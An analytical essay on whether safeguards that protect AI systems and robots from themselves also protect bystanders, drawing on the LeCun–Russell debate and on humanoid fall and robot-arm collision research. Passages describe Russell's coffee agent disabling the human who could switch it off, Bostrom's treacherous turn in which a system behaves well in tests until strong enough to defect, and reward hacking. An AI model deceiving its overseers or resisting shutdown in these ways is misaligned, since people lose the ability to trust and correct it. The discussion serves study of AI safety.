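# Do the safeguards that make AI systems useful also make them safe for others?

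## The claim and how to test it

Developers of robots and software agents have to protect their machines from themselves. A walking robot that breaks a leg in every fall is useless, and so is a program that deletes the files it needs. Developers therefore add sensors, limits, rules and training. These are self-protective safeguards, which protect the system itself or its owner's task from damage. Safeguards for others protect people and property outside the system. They matter most to third parties, people who don't own, operate or use a system but can still be hurt by it. A recurring argument in discussions of AI safety is that, since nobody can build a useful machine without protecting it from itself, developers will have learned how to build safeguards by the time their systems could endanger anyone else.

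A short version of the argument appears in the comments on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers who work on AI safety. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, posted there in 2019, reproduces a Facebook debate between the computer scientists Yann LeCun, Stuart Russell and several colleagues. One commenter recognised a familiar pattern in which an advocate of safety warns that AI without the right safeguards might destroy us, a sceptic asks why anybody would build it without them, and the two talk past each other although both want safeguards. Another commenter partly sided with the sceptic, arguing that while an AI still knows little about the world or the consequences of its actions, its developers have to stop it from destroying itself. They must keep a robot from jumping off something too high or taking itself apart, and a program from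 flooding its own network connection with traffic. Solving these problems "would give you a bunch of knowledge of safeguards", the commenter wrote. By this argument, a team without such experience could plausibly build a dangerous AI only if a system can become radically more capable without needing any safeguards along the way.

One reader doubted that self-protection needs engineered safeguards, since an AI might learn it by trial and error. That reader thought developers were more likely to impose limits, such as cutting internet access, after an AI had damaged outside infrastructure. Another reader accepted the premise but questioned the inference, because an AI might acquire everything it needs to avoid long drops and keep its body intact, and so become safe enough for its own further development, without acquiring anything that protects what people value.

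The same reply separated two things the original commenter could have meant. One is that experience counts only for the particular thing a team has had to protect, so a team that has spent years protecting its robot is still a beginner at protecting bystanders. The other is that building any safeguard teaches general skills, which the team can then use to protect bystanders too. The replier was not comfortable relying on such transfer, but said they had not looked into it "a great deal". Someone else compared the developers to parents, who spend much of a child's first years stopping it from injuring itself. The comparison is apt, though parents also have to teach the child separately not to hit other children.

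### The coffee robot and the car without brakes

The debate had started with an article in *Scientific American* in which LeCun, who worked at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. Russell answered with a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent collects rewards by choosing actions that lead to various states with set probabilities. The agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee and has no built-in survival instinct. A human may switch the agent off, with probability *p*, but the agent can press a button that switches off the human. If the coffee is worth 1 and nothing else can go wrong, leaving the human alone is worth 1 − *p* on average and pressing the button is worth 1, so the best policy is to press the button however small *p* is.

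This is a problem for the claim about safeguards, because the agent's self-protection is what harms the human. Zador objected that attacking people is risky for a robot, since people retaliate. If that risk adds a penalty *c* for pressing the button, the agent presses it only when *p* is greater than *c*. This makes the attack less likely, but the agent still gives no weight to the human's safety.

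LeCun thought any competent designer would include terms in the objective that act as safeguards, and a way to add more when unforeseen behaviour appeared. He compared worrying about the coffee robot to warning that cars without brakes will kill people: "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" Richard Mallah, another participant, replied that there are too many caveats to write each one into an objective, and that people have strong reasons to make money from AI before it is safe enough. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook, his employer, stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof that a company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system, while LeCun saw it as an ordinary case of a company noticing bad side effects and responding to them. Yoshua Bengio, who steered the discussion, worried that as systems grow more powerful, each such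 mistake will do more harm and leave less time to react.

### Three ways the claim can be true

The brakes and the jumping robot support the claim for different reasons, and evidence for one reason may leave the others untested.

With shared protection, the same safeguard protects both the system and others. A car that cannot stop will wreck itself and whatever it hits, so brakes bought to save the car also protect pedestrians. This works wherever a single event would damage both. The commenter's examples fit this pattern to different degrees. A limit on outgoing traffic keeps a program from overloading its own connection and also protects the computers at the other end, although a limit that suits a fast connection may still be far too high for a small website. Keeping a robot from jumping off a roof helps anyone underneath, but keeping it from unscrewing its own arm helps only its owner.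 LeCun also mentioned seat belts, which early cars lacked, but they don't protect pedestrians.

Transferred skill, the broader possibility in the forum exchange, means that a team learns methods from building self-protective safeguards and then uses them to protect others. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made perhaps the best general case for it in a comment quoted in Ben Pace's essay *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019). Shah wrote that people build useful things when they "understand how things work and put them together in a deliberate way". Things put together at random either fail or have unintended side effects. Understanding a system better should therefore help with everything its makers want from it, including the safety of bystanders.

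Language models offer some evidence that methods do transfer. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, making behaviour that earns a numerical reward more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from people's judgements of the model's answers. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) point out in *Safeguarding the safeguards* that developers have used this technique both to improve summaries of text and to make models decline harmful requests. They also describe how OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible to users. When a tester posed as an anti-AI radical, this early version suggested assassinating specific leaders of the field, whom it named. OpenAI, which never intended to release that version, then ran a further round of the same kind of training to make the model less harmful. The company could reuse the method, but the protection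 came only after it trained the model specifically for that purpose.

A deployment gate depends on customers and regulators more than on engineering. Developers do the safety work because nobody will buy or permit the system until it is safe for others. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, illustrated this with a robot that is supposed to clean a house as well as a human cleaner. If its developers hand-code a reward for removing dust, the robot may throw out dusty valuables or rip apart a couch cushion to find the dust inside. Garfinkel doubted that any simple line of code could capture everything a householder cares about. Until developers solve this safety problem by learning to give the robot better goals, he argued, they have nothing that anyone would want to deploy.

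Russell makes a more general point, in a remark that Luke Muehlhauser quotes in a reply to LeCun, that a system optimising some variables often pushes the unconstrained ones to extreme values. The cleaning robot's objective includes dust but not the state of the cushions, so the robot can tear any amount of fabric to remove slightly more dust. Adding a penalty for torn cushions would still leave the curtains unprotected.

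In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend the gate from one product to the whole course of adoption. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They argue that organisations normally give a system consequential decisions only after it has performed reliably in less critical work, and that a system without common sense would fail long before that. They expect market forces to be the main barrier to badly controlled AI, which makes too many errors to be worth its price.

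### Costs that fall on someone else

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) opens its list of theses with the opposite view, that AI safety "will not be solved on its own". One reason to believe this is that the people who make decisions about a system do not bear all of the harm it causes. Economists call the harm that falls on others an externality. For example, a family whose wood stove leaks smoke into the living room will repair it that week, but may do nothing for years if the chimney sends smoke into the neighbours' bedroom, because the family still gets its heat.

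Garfinkel's robot resembles the leaking stove, since the cushions belong to the customer. If it had emptied its dust over the neighbour's fence, the customer might have been satisfied. During the debate, Russell wrote that externalities are the things an objective leaves out and that get damaged when a system optimises that objective. A government can measure and tax air pollution, but he thought it much harder to put a price on the manipulation of people's preferences.

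Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge the problem and list industries that had it. Companies competed by cutting safety in American garment factories, meatpacking plants, steamboats and mines, and in early aviation, because they could pass the costs to others and because customers and workers found safety hard to judge. Regulation ended these races by making companies bear the costs. They find that safety has benefited self-driving car companies commercially but has done much less for social media companies, whose harms are hard to trace to a product. Whether the market rejects unsafe systems therefore depends partly on law and on evidence about who caused what. Where either is missing, customers reject only the systems that fail them, even if other systems harm other people.

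A partly safe system can even be worse than an unsafe one. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley" between a system so unreliable that its developer won't release it and one so reliable that everyone gains from its release. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a release brings a benefit of 10 to the developer and 50 to society as a whole, including the developer. A serious accident causes a loss of 100 to the developer and 10,000 to society. The developer gains on average from a release if the chance of an accident is below 10 per cent, but society gains only if it is below 0.5 per cent. At 20 per cent, the developer would lose on average, so it doesn't release the system. If engineers cut the chance to 5 per cent, the developer releases it and gains 5 on average, while society loses 450.

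In this example the engineers made the system four times as safe and left everyone else worse off. The width of the valley depends on how much of the damage a developer would have to pay for, and Guest and colleagues say they have not tried to estimate this for AI companies. They propose licences that would let a regulator block a release when its risk exceeds what society will accept. Such licences would close the valley, but they require legislation and would not result from better engineering.

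Commercial pressure also acts on what buyers can see, so it can reward a system that only appears to do what users want. Guest and colleagues cite a robot that was trained to grasp objects but learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, which human evaluators mistook for a grasp. Training that removes a chatbot's embarrassing outbursts raises a similar worry. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, misbehaved in public, and existing training methods could probably have made the misbehaviour less blatant. Guest and colleagues suggest that the failure may have been good for the world, because it alerted people to a problem that those methods would not necessarily solve in more capable systems.

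### When good behaviour stops being evidence

Ordinary remedies such as liability, licences and better tests could address the objections so far. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised an objection that is harder to answer in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that circulates under the title *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. He imagines years in which driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians. Investigators blame errors of judgement, engineers build smarter systems, and accidents fall. People conclude from good data that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a far more general system in a sandbox, a computing environment that limits what a program can read, change or reach. The system's behaviour improves as its intelligence grows, so they release it, and it turns against them.

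Bostrom's summary is that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". A weak system does best by cooperating, whatever its goals are, but a strong one may no longer need to. This change can happen even if the system did not plan it from the start. Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For a long time it does this by being helpful and earning money, but eventually it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably. The AI behaved honestly in every earlier test, and none of those tests gave any warning of the change.

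If Bostrom is right, gradual adoption fails when it matters most, because a dangerous system would also build up a good record in minor tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can handle during development and use. They note that evaluators already test for it and can examine the inside of a system, and that advances in AI also improve detection. Guest and colleagues still described such deception as hypothetical in 2023, but two years later Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that leading models had shown some degree of it. Whether detection will keep up is still in dispute.

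Pace's essay disputes the argument that skill in making AI systems useful carries over to making them safe. He agrees with Shah that understanding a system helps people make it useful, but denies that this is enough for safety when the system may work against its makers. Russell often says that building bridges that stay up is part of building bridges. Pace asks the reader to imagine a bridge that searches for its own weak points and hides them until it can bring itself down all at once. Its builders would need the skills of a security expert as well as those of an engineer.

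His other example is a prison that sends inmates to do maintenance work in its offices. The guards start watching office block 17, where they reward good work and punish plotting. The work there improves, but the inmates dig their tunnel from block 18. The watching has made the inmates more useful without making the prison more secure. Pace sees the same problem in LeCun's plan to add new terms to the objective whenever bad behaviour appears. The plan suits a system that merely malfunctions, but a capable adversary may already be doing damage before anyone notices the flaw.

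Shah replied in the comments below the essay that powerful systems might not pursue explicit goals, or that people's abilities might grow along with those of their machines, so that no system ever becomes vastly stronger than its overseers. He also suggested that developers might make each small increase in intelligence safe and use the result to design the next. He agreed that failures would have to be very rare, and preferred to avoid creating a powerful adversary rather than try to defend against one. All of this assumed that AI improves continuously, he said, and a sudden jump would make him much less optimistic. The original forum commenter had made the same exception for systems that gain capability radically. Both arguments therefore depend on AI improving slowly enough for people to learn about each danger before they face it.

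### Four questions for each case

Although evidence from AI systems already in use cannot settle what a future superintelligence would do, it can show whether work on self-protection has also protected other people so far, and how. Answering four questions establishes this for any particular case.

1. Whom did the developers build the safeguard to protect? A device that engineers designed for bystanders and that also happens to save the machine is no evidence for the claim, because the benefit ran in the other direction.
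2. Who loses when it fails? An owner who suffers along with the bystander has a reason to keep the safeguard in order. If only the bystander suffers, the cost is an externality.
3. What carried over to the protection of others? It may be the device itself, which is shared protection, or a method that the team reused, which is transferred skill. If neither did, buyers or regulators may still have held the system back until someone made it safe.
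4. What did somebody have to add, and who made them add it? The addition might be a sensor that detects people, a penalty for harm the original objective ignored, or a law. The more a case needed, the less of the protection came free with a working machine.

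## Humanoid robots that learn to fall

A two-legged robot stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance. Its feet cover a small area and most of its weight sits high above them, so a hard push, a slippery surface or an unseen step can tip it further than its controller can correct. It also falls if a motor fails or the power is lost. *Direction-changing fall control of humanoid robots* (Goswami, Yun and colleagues, 2013) cites an estimate that a full-sized robot toppled by a mild push reaches the ground in 800 to 900 milliseconds. Humanoids are also typically heavy and hard. Prather and Keller collected data on more than 160 models for a study group of the engineering association IEEE (*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, 2025). The average humanoid stood 163 centimetres tall and weighed 66 kilograms, and all but two makers covered their robots in metal, carbon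 fibre or hard plastic.

A fall can break a humanoid's cameras, laser scanners and joints, and the owner can't use the robot while it waits for repair. Lee and Goswami (2013), in *Fall on Backpack*, considered humanoids so fragile and expensive that a researcher might never want to knock one over on purpose, and they tested their method only in simulation. A fall also endangers anyone standing beside the robot. If safeguards that protect a robot also protect people in any situation, falling is likely to be one.

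### A reflex for breaking falls

In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a protective reflex for the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid with 29 motorised joints. The robot's usual walking controller runs while a small neural network monitors for a fall that the robot can no longer avoid. When the network detects one, it hands control to a separate policy, a learned rule that turns sensor readings into movements. This policy is inactive at all other times, so it cannot interfere with normal walking.

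To train the network, the team disturbed a simulated robot in six ways that had made real robots fall: sensor noise, pushes, slips, trips, control delays, and differences between the robot's real mechanics and its model of them. They combined up to three at a time and recorded 81,920 sequences. The network's inputs are the robot's tilt, its rotation speed, and the position and speed of every joint.

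A stumble turns into a fall gradually, which made the sequences hard to label. The team marked the first two thirds of each sequence as safe and the last moments before impact as falling, and left the ambiguous part in between out of training. With the last 200 milliseconds marked as falling, the network gave about 0.41 seconds of warning and mistook 0.06 per cent of stable states for falls. Marking the last 400 milliseconds lengthened the warning to 0.70 seconds but raised false alarms to 0.16 per cent.

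The protective policy came from reinforcement learning, mostly through penalties for damage. For each part of the robot that strikes the ground or another part, the contact penalty is

*w* × max(*F* − *mg*, 0)

where *F* is the force of the contact, *mg* is the part's own weight and *w* is a sensitivity that the engineers chose from the cost of replacing the part and its importance to the robot. They set *w* at 1,000 for sensitive parts such as the head and hands, 1 for the shins and shoulders, and 0.5 for the torso, thighs and elbows. A force of 500 newtons beyond the part's weight therefore costs 250 points on the torso and 500,000 on a hand. The total adds the average penalty over all the parts in contact to 0.3 times the largest one, which encourages the robot to spread the load and avoid a single hard blow. Another term compares the force passing through each joint with the load it can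 bear, and a further one penalises twisting forces above a motor's rated limit. Smaller penalties discourage jerky movement.

The team then compared the policy with simpler responses in more than 5,000 simulated falls. One was damping mode, in which the joints resist movement but aren't driven toward any particular position.

| Average result in simulation | Walking controller keeps running | Damping mode | SafeFall |
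|---|---|---|---|
| Peak twisting force on a joint (newton-metres) | 613 | 304 | 132 |
| Peak contact force (newtons) | 4,036 | 3,138 | 1,279 |
| Rate of contact with protected parts | 99% | 56% | 0.7% |

In simulation, Meng and colleagues' main result was that SafeFall cut joint torque by 78.4 per cent and contact force by 68.3 per cent compared with a robot that keeps trying to walk as it falls. On a real G1, peak impulse, the force of the impact added up over 100 milliseconds, was 22.1 per cent lower with SafeFall than in damping mode. The gap between these figures does not mean that the method failed outside the simulator, because the real test used a different measure and a stronger baseline. On a similar measure of impulse, the simulated advantage over damping mode was only about 18 per cent.

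The real robot survived pushes from several directions, a misstep off a 30-centimetre platform and trips while running at 3 metres per second. It braced itself with its elbows and flipped its hands up, away from the ground. In simulation, the policy also learned movements no human could copy, such as turning the waist 180 degrees.

### What the rewards leave out

In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025) trained the same model of robot with fewer assumptions about how it should fall. All nine terms of their reward are penalties. They cover contact forces, with extra penalties for the head, torso and pelvis, as well as the body's speed, joints hitting their end stops, and excessive or abrupt motor effort. The robot learned to form a triangle with its arms, which spreads the impact over several joints, and to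 splay its legs to lower its center of mass.

The researchers tested this policy in 162 simulated set-ups in which the robot stood or walked and then received a push or lost the use of a motor. The policy had the lowest contact forces and the lowest energy of movement, but holding the starting pose was gentler on the joints' end stops. Going limp did worst on all three measures. When a researcher pushed a real G1 as it walked in place, the robot braced itself with the same triangle.

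Neither reward includes a term for people nearby. Neither policy could use one as it stands, because both receive information only about the robot's own body and cannot tell an empty room from a crowded one. The SafeFall formula counts only damage to the robot, so it would probably score a fall onto a person as better than the same fall onto concrete, since a softer landing lowers the contact force. The robot could not, however, aim for such a landing.

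The protective movements could still help or harm a bystander by accident. Shi and colleagues measured the energy of each moving part to indicate how much damage it might suffer in a collision, and that energy also affects how hard the part would hit a person. Their policy lowered the total energy but shifted a larger share to the shoulders and elbows. Penalising the body's speed also discourages the robot from sliding or rolling across the floor. SafeFall instead uses controlled rolling to spread the impact over a longer time, but a robot that rolls or throws out an arm may reach someone a stiff fall would have missed. Neither team tested this. Both left perception of the surroundings to future work. Meng and colleagues want it to help the robot cope with stairs and ledges, and Shi and colleagues want it to help the robot interact properly with nearby objects as it falls.

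### Padding that protects both sides

*Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers better evidence that one safeguard can protect both a robot and others. The team covered the most exposed parts of a 42-kilogram humanoid, the ENGINEAI PM01, with a material that stays soft in slow movement but stiffens within a millisecond of a blow. Makers of protective gear for extreme sports already use such materials. The team aimed from the start to protect the robot's surroundings, including bystanders, as well as the robot itself.

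They first dropped a 5-kilogram weight from a height of 1 metre onto samples, following a European test for protective clothing. The peak force was 86.8 kilonewtons without padding, 25.8 with a 6-millimetre layer and 11.2 with a 12-millimetre layer. These figures are for a small weight hitting a sample on a rigid support. A falling PM01 releases about four times as much energy as the test weight if its centre of mass drops by only half a metre.

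Next the team dropped individual joints onto concrete from 1 metre. Bare joints failed after about twenty drops, when their structure deformed or their gears jammed. By forty drops their shells had cracked and the floor was visibly damaged. Padded joints still worked after more than forty drops and left no mark on the floor. Without padding, the complete PM01 robot broke down within three falls, with cracked housings, damaged circuit boards and jammed motors. With padding, it survived more than thirty falls, a tumble down a long staircase and a drop from a second-storey platform.

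Two further tests measured the pressure the robot exerted on what it hit. When the team pushed it over onto a pressure-sensitive film, padding cut the highest pressure on the floor from 122.8 to 71.6 megapascals. When its arm struck a punching bag at a fixed speed, padding cut the highest pressure from 19.4 to 8.0 megapascals. The padding reduced the impact on both the robot and what it hit, so an owner who buys it to save on repairs also makes the robot less dangerous in a collision.

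However, Wang and colleagues did not test the padding against a human body or a crash-test dummy, so these numbers do not measure the risk of injury to a person. They used simulated falls to choose the thickness and position of the pads, based on where falls harmed the robot most, mainly its sides and protruding joints. A different part might hit a person, and the cameras and laser scanners remain uncovered. Padding also does not reduce the robot's weight, and Prather and Keller warn that a collapsing humanoid of 60 kilograms or more could trap a toddler, a pet or an elderly person underneath it.

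The benefit to others depends on how engineers protect the robot. Makers can also toughen a humanoid with thicker or stronger metal, but Wang and colleagues point out that the added mass makes each impact more destructive. A heavier shell might satisfy an owner who cares only about repair bills, but it would make the robot more dangerous to everyone nearby.

### Steering the fall away from people

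Long before SafeFall, a few researchers studied bystander safety as a separate problem. In *Safe Fall*, Yun, Goswami and Sakagami (2009) simulated a robot similar to Honda's Asimo that changes the direction of its fall to avoid a person or an object. A toppling robot rotates about one edge of the area its feet cover. If it quickly lifts a foot or takes a step, that edge moves and the robot falls another way. It can also swing its limbs to shift its angular momentum and nudge its body towards the chosen side.

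Goswami and colleagues later tried this on a small real robot, the NAO. They divided the half-circle in front of it into four equal sectors, put dolls in three of them and pushed the robot from behind. As they moved the dolls between trials, the robot fell into whichever sector was empty. The control was rough. In one experiment the robot lifted its right leg and fell about 90 degrees to the side, although the controller had predicted 114 degrees. Its motors sometimes stalled under the load, and the system could update its commands only about 30 times a second, compared with 1,000 in simulation. The researchers also assumed that the robot always knew the dolls' positions and sizes and that the dolls stayed still, whereas a real bystander would probably try to get out of the way.

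Goswami and colleagues describe limiting damage to the robot and limiting damage to others as "distinctly different goals". Much like SafeFall's, their decision procedure starts with a program that detects when a fall is unavoidable. The controller then checks whether anyone or anything is within reach. If the space is empty, the robot falls in the way that damages it least. Otherwise, its first priority is to avoid the obstacle. The robot has only a fraction of a second for both manoeuvres, and the step that protects a bystander may leave it badly placed to limit its own damage.

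Much of SafeFall could be reused to steer falls away from people. Its alarm, 0.4 seconds before impact, is what a steering controller needs, and its simulated falls would help train one. It lacks sensors that locate people, a penalty for hitting them, and a rule that ranks that penalty above damage to the robot. So far, methods have passed from steering research to self-protection. Two of the steering researchers, Yun and Goswami, later published *Tripod Fall* (2014), which describes a way to stop a falling robot partway down to reduce damage. Meng and colleagues' review of earlier work covers *Tripod Fall* and *Fall on Backpack* but not the steering experiments.

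### When the emergency stop causes the fall

The usual way to make an industrial machine safe is to cut its power. A robot arm bolted to the floor then stays where it is, particularly if brakes lock its joints. A humanoid needs active control to stay upright, so it can fall when it loses power. Prather and Keller caution that even locking every joint may not prevent a fall, because engineers must assume that a locked pose is unstable. *Beyond the Collision*, an article in the trade magazine Machine Design, warns that the fall could be more dangerous than the hazard that led someone to press the emergency stop.

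Cutting the power also disables most of the safeguards researchers have built for falls, because steering a fall and the protective policies of Meng, Shi and their colleagues all need working motors. An abrupt stop leaves a robot much like the limp one that did worst in Shi and colleagues' tests. Here the robot's owner and the bystander both want a stop that keeps the motors running until the robot is safely down or standing firmly. Padding still works without power, and Wang and colleagues included power failures in their tests.

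Prather and Keller sketch a different response, in which the robot prepares for a stop whenever a person comes close. It would plant both feet and stand almost still, in a pose from which it would fall away from the person if the power failed. The protected zone might extend as far as the robot is tall, and further in the direction it is moving. They offer this only as an illustration. The approach would need a test to prove that a robot can fall in a chosen direction, and in 2025 no standard contained a method for testing balance safeguards.

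Older standards are written for robots whose base is fixed or stable at rest. The American standard for mobile industrial robots does not exclude legs, but it covers tipping only when a payload is too heavy or too far from the base. The 2014 edition of the international standard for personal care robots requires makers to minimise the risk of overturning and refers them to stability tests for wheelchairs. Prather and Keller add that engineers normally rate a safety function by its dangerous failures per hour. That measure suits a switch or a sensor, but a balancing robot can fall on a wet floor even when all its components are working.

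ISO, the international standards body, is preparing a standard for these machines. Its committee draft, 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". The public summary's definition of the robots therefore includes the emergency-stop problem, but the summary contains no rule for solving it. The standard is also limited to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. Humanoids in shops and homes fall under ISO's standard for service robots, a new edition of which is awaiting final approval. Novanta's *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, an account by a supplier to the industry, describes a three-year timetable for the work on humanoids, starting in July 2025, which would put publication in 2028.

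Such robots are already on sale, although the new standard is unfinished. They work at industrial sites, according to the proposal for the standard, which the British standards body BSI published. The Chinese government wants to be able to deploy humanoids by the ten thousand (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028*, 2026). On 2 December 2026, its industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for mandatory national standards, including one on the mechanical safety of humanoids (Zhou and Zhang, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, 2026). *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that researchers, too, were slow to adapt the main safety standards to the new technology.

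So far, the deployment gate holds back some uses more than others. Prather and Keller expect that without dedicated standards, the market will either stagnate or move ahead without adequate assurances of safety. They recommend that companies keep gaining experience with humanoids around people in the meantime, and say the lack of a standard should not block adoption entirely.

### Would any reward have done?

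Falling robots give some support to the LessWrong reader who thought an AI might learn self-protection by trial and error. Simulated falls take only computing time, so a robot can break itself thousands of times before its makers risk a real one. Shi and colleagues' robot learned to make a triangle with its arms, and SafeFall learned to spin its waist, without being told to. If robots can find such tricks from almost any reward, their makers may end up with a tougher machine without understanding safeguards any better.

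Robots trained only to walk and keep their balance did not learn to fall safely, so the experiments don't support the claim that almost any reward will do. In SafeFall's tests, the walking controller brought the protected parts into contact in 99 per cent of cases. In Shi and colleagues' tests, a similar controller did worse than a robot that held its starting pose, both on contact force and on blows to the joints' end stops. The choice of practice falls also mattered. When SafeFall's training started only from random poses and used a simplified collision model, protected parts made contact in 43 per cent of cases. The rate dropped to 0.7 per cent once the team added a full collision model and falls that began with a real loss of balance.

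Even a reward designed for safe falling could encourage damaging falls. Shi and colleagues at first rewarded the robot for bracing itself with its arms. It learned to drive its straight arms into the ground, which earned the reward but would probably have broken a real robot's joints. This is reward hacking, in which a system scores well in training by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. The team replaced that reward with a penalty for the damage itself.

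Wang and colleagues first tried to train their padded robot with an ordinary reward, but it never learned to fall usefully. They then filmed an expert who wore the same padding and fell on purpose, adapted the movements to fit the robot, and rewarded it for imitating them. This guidance let them add a bonus for touching the ground with designated parts such as the forearms.

The engineers therefore had to learn a lot about safeguards. Meng and colleagues had to decide how much worse a broken hand is than a scraped thigh, look up the load each joint can carry, and discard false forces that arose where parts of the simulated body overlapped. A team protecting bystanders would also need to define harm and check whether the robot can earn a high reward while still causing it. But Meng and colleagues could work from a parts list and motor specifications. A reward that protects people requires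 evidence that experience with broken robot hands doesn't provide, such as how much force a child's head can withstand. Engineers have had to collect limits for the human body separately for robot arms that work beside people.

Learning by imitation may leave engineers with less to design. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) presents a single policy that prevents falls, softens impacts and gets the robot back up, without a heavily engineered reward. Its makers still have to choose whose falls to copy, and people fall in ways that protect themselves. Goswami and colleagues found almost nothing in the research on human falls about people changing direction as they go down, and suspected that the manoeuvre is rare in nature. A robot trained on human falls would probably learn to shield its head, but its makers would have to add the ability to steer its fall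 away from other people separately.

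## Robot arms that stop on contact

Unlike a humanoid, a robot arm bolted to a factory floor can simply stop when it hits something. But it first has to detect the collision, and without a detector it may push harder. KUKA (2015), a German robot maker, explains in a manual for the engineers who install its arms that when a robot runs into an object, the controller raises the motors' torque, or twisting force, to overcome the resistance. This may break the object, the tool or the arm itself.

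Manufacturers developed detectors to prevent this damage. Similar sensing now helps protect people who work beside unfenced robots, so robot arms let us directly compare a safeguard for the machine with one for others.

### Detecting a collision from the motors

A collision detector of this kind needs no camera or touch-sensitive skin. The controller has a mathematical model of the arm and uses it to predict how much torque each motor should need at every moment. *Proprioceptive Robot Collision Detection through Gaussian Process Regression*, a 2019 paper on such detectors, sets out the basic calculation:

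external torque = torque predicted by the model − torque measured at the motors

The prediction mainly covers the torque the arm needs to accelerate, to counter the forces created by its own rotation and to hold itself up against gravity. If nothing touches the arm, the difference between the measured and predicted torque should be zero, but it never quite is, because the model is imperfect and the measurements are noisy. Engineers therefore set a threshold, typically after letting the arm move freely for a while and recording how large the difference becomes. As an invented example, suppose the model predicts 40 newton-metres for one joint and the threshold is 10. The controller ignores a measurement of 45 but stops the arm at 55.

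This calculation depends on acceleration, which is hard to measure cleanly. Many detectors avoid it by using momentum, as *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) explains for legged robots. The controller works out the momentum *p̂* that the machine should have, given the torques its motors have applied, and compares it with the actual momentum *p*:

*r* = *K*(*p* − *p̂*)

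The result *r* estimates the external torque with a slight delay, and the controller signals a collision when *r* passes a threshold. The gain *K* determines how quickly the estimate responds. *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* (2025) states that a poorly chosen *K* can cause false alarms, which make the robot less productive. An owner who loses production to false alarms has a reason to make the detector less sensitive.

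### Sold to protect equipment

The makers' documents show that they built these detectors for the robots' owners. Mitsubishi's motor controllers already stopped a robot when they registered an excessive error, but according to *Functions set with parameters*, a chapter of a company manual, this was no longer enough to protect grippers, arms, workpieces and nearby equipment as robots became faster and their motors larger. In its sales sheet for *Collision Detection*, ABB promises "superior protection for your equipment and work pieces". FANUC America's *Collision Detection* page advertises less damage and less unplanned downtime, and SEW-Eurodrive's *Collision detection (CollisionDetection)* also stresses the cost of idle machines.

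ABB's detector stops the arm and then backs it a short way along its path to release the pressure. In the manual, also titled *Collision Detection*, ABB warns that the function "cannot protect equipment from damage at a full speed collision". The warning is about equipment, but it also gives reason to doubt that the function would protect a person. Yamaha addresses human safety directly in describing a different feature, the software limits on how far a robot may move. It calls this "not a safety-related function intended to protect the human body" and tells users to fit mechanical stops for that purpose.

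KUKA's collision detector can accept many compromises because only equipment is at stake. It learns the normal torques for a program over two or three runs. It does not monitor torques for roughly the first 700 milliseconds of a movement, because starting takes so much force that the detector could mistake it for a collision. After someone changes the robot's speed setting, the detector is much less sensitive for another two or three runs. It does not work in the slow manual mode used to set up and test programs, where KUKA protects the operator with measures such as a speed limit and an enabling switch. Users can also widen the tolerance, rewrite the robot's response to a collision or turn the detector off.

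These are reasonable choices for protecting a gripper, since a detector that misses an occasional collision still pays for itself. But the arm could hit a person standing next to it in the first 700 milliseconds, or on the first run after a change of speed.

### Crash tests with a dummy and a volunteer

Researchers at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, did much of the work of applying contact detection to people. They developed a 14-kilogram arm, the LWRIII, for physical contact with humans. It has a torque sensor in each of its seven joints and detects collisions by the momentum method. *Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009) describes tests at the crash-test centre of the German automobile club ADAC, in which the arm struck a standard car-crash dummy at 0.2 to 2 metres per second.

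Instruments recorded the effects on the dummy's head, neck and chest 20,000 times a second. Every injury score was in the lowest quarter of the safest band used by EuroNCAP, the European car safety programme. The researchers then let the arm hit a volunteer at up to 2.7 metres per second on the chest, abdomen and shoulder, and up to 1.5 metres per second on the head. Although they had programmed the arm to keep moving after a collision, the volunteer was not injured.

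Contact detection did not contribute to the good scores. When the arm struck the dummy's head at 2 metres per second, the peak of the impact lasted only 6 to 10 milliseconds and was practically over before the torque in the joints began to rise. The team also triggered the robot's response with an accelerometer at the point of impact, which served as an ideally fast detector. The injury scores stayed the same because the motors could not remove energy from the arm quickly enough, though soft padding did reduce the impact.

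At 1 metre per second and above, the same blows also risked damaging the robot, loading its joints beyond their specified maximum for several milliseconds. This load reached the joints after the blow reached the head. In a hard, unobstructed collision, a fast reaction to contact could therefore help protect the joints, but it would not make the blow any gentler for the person.

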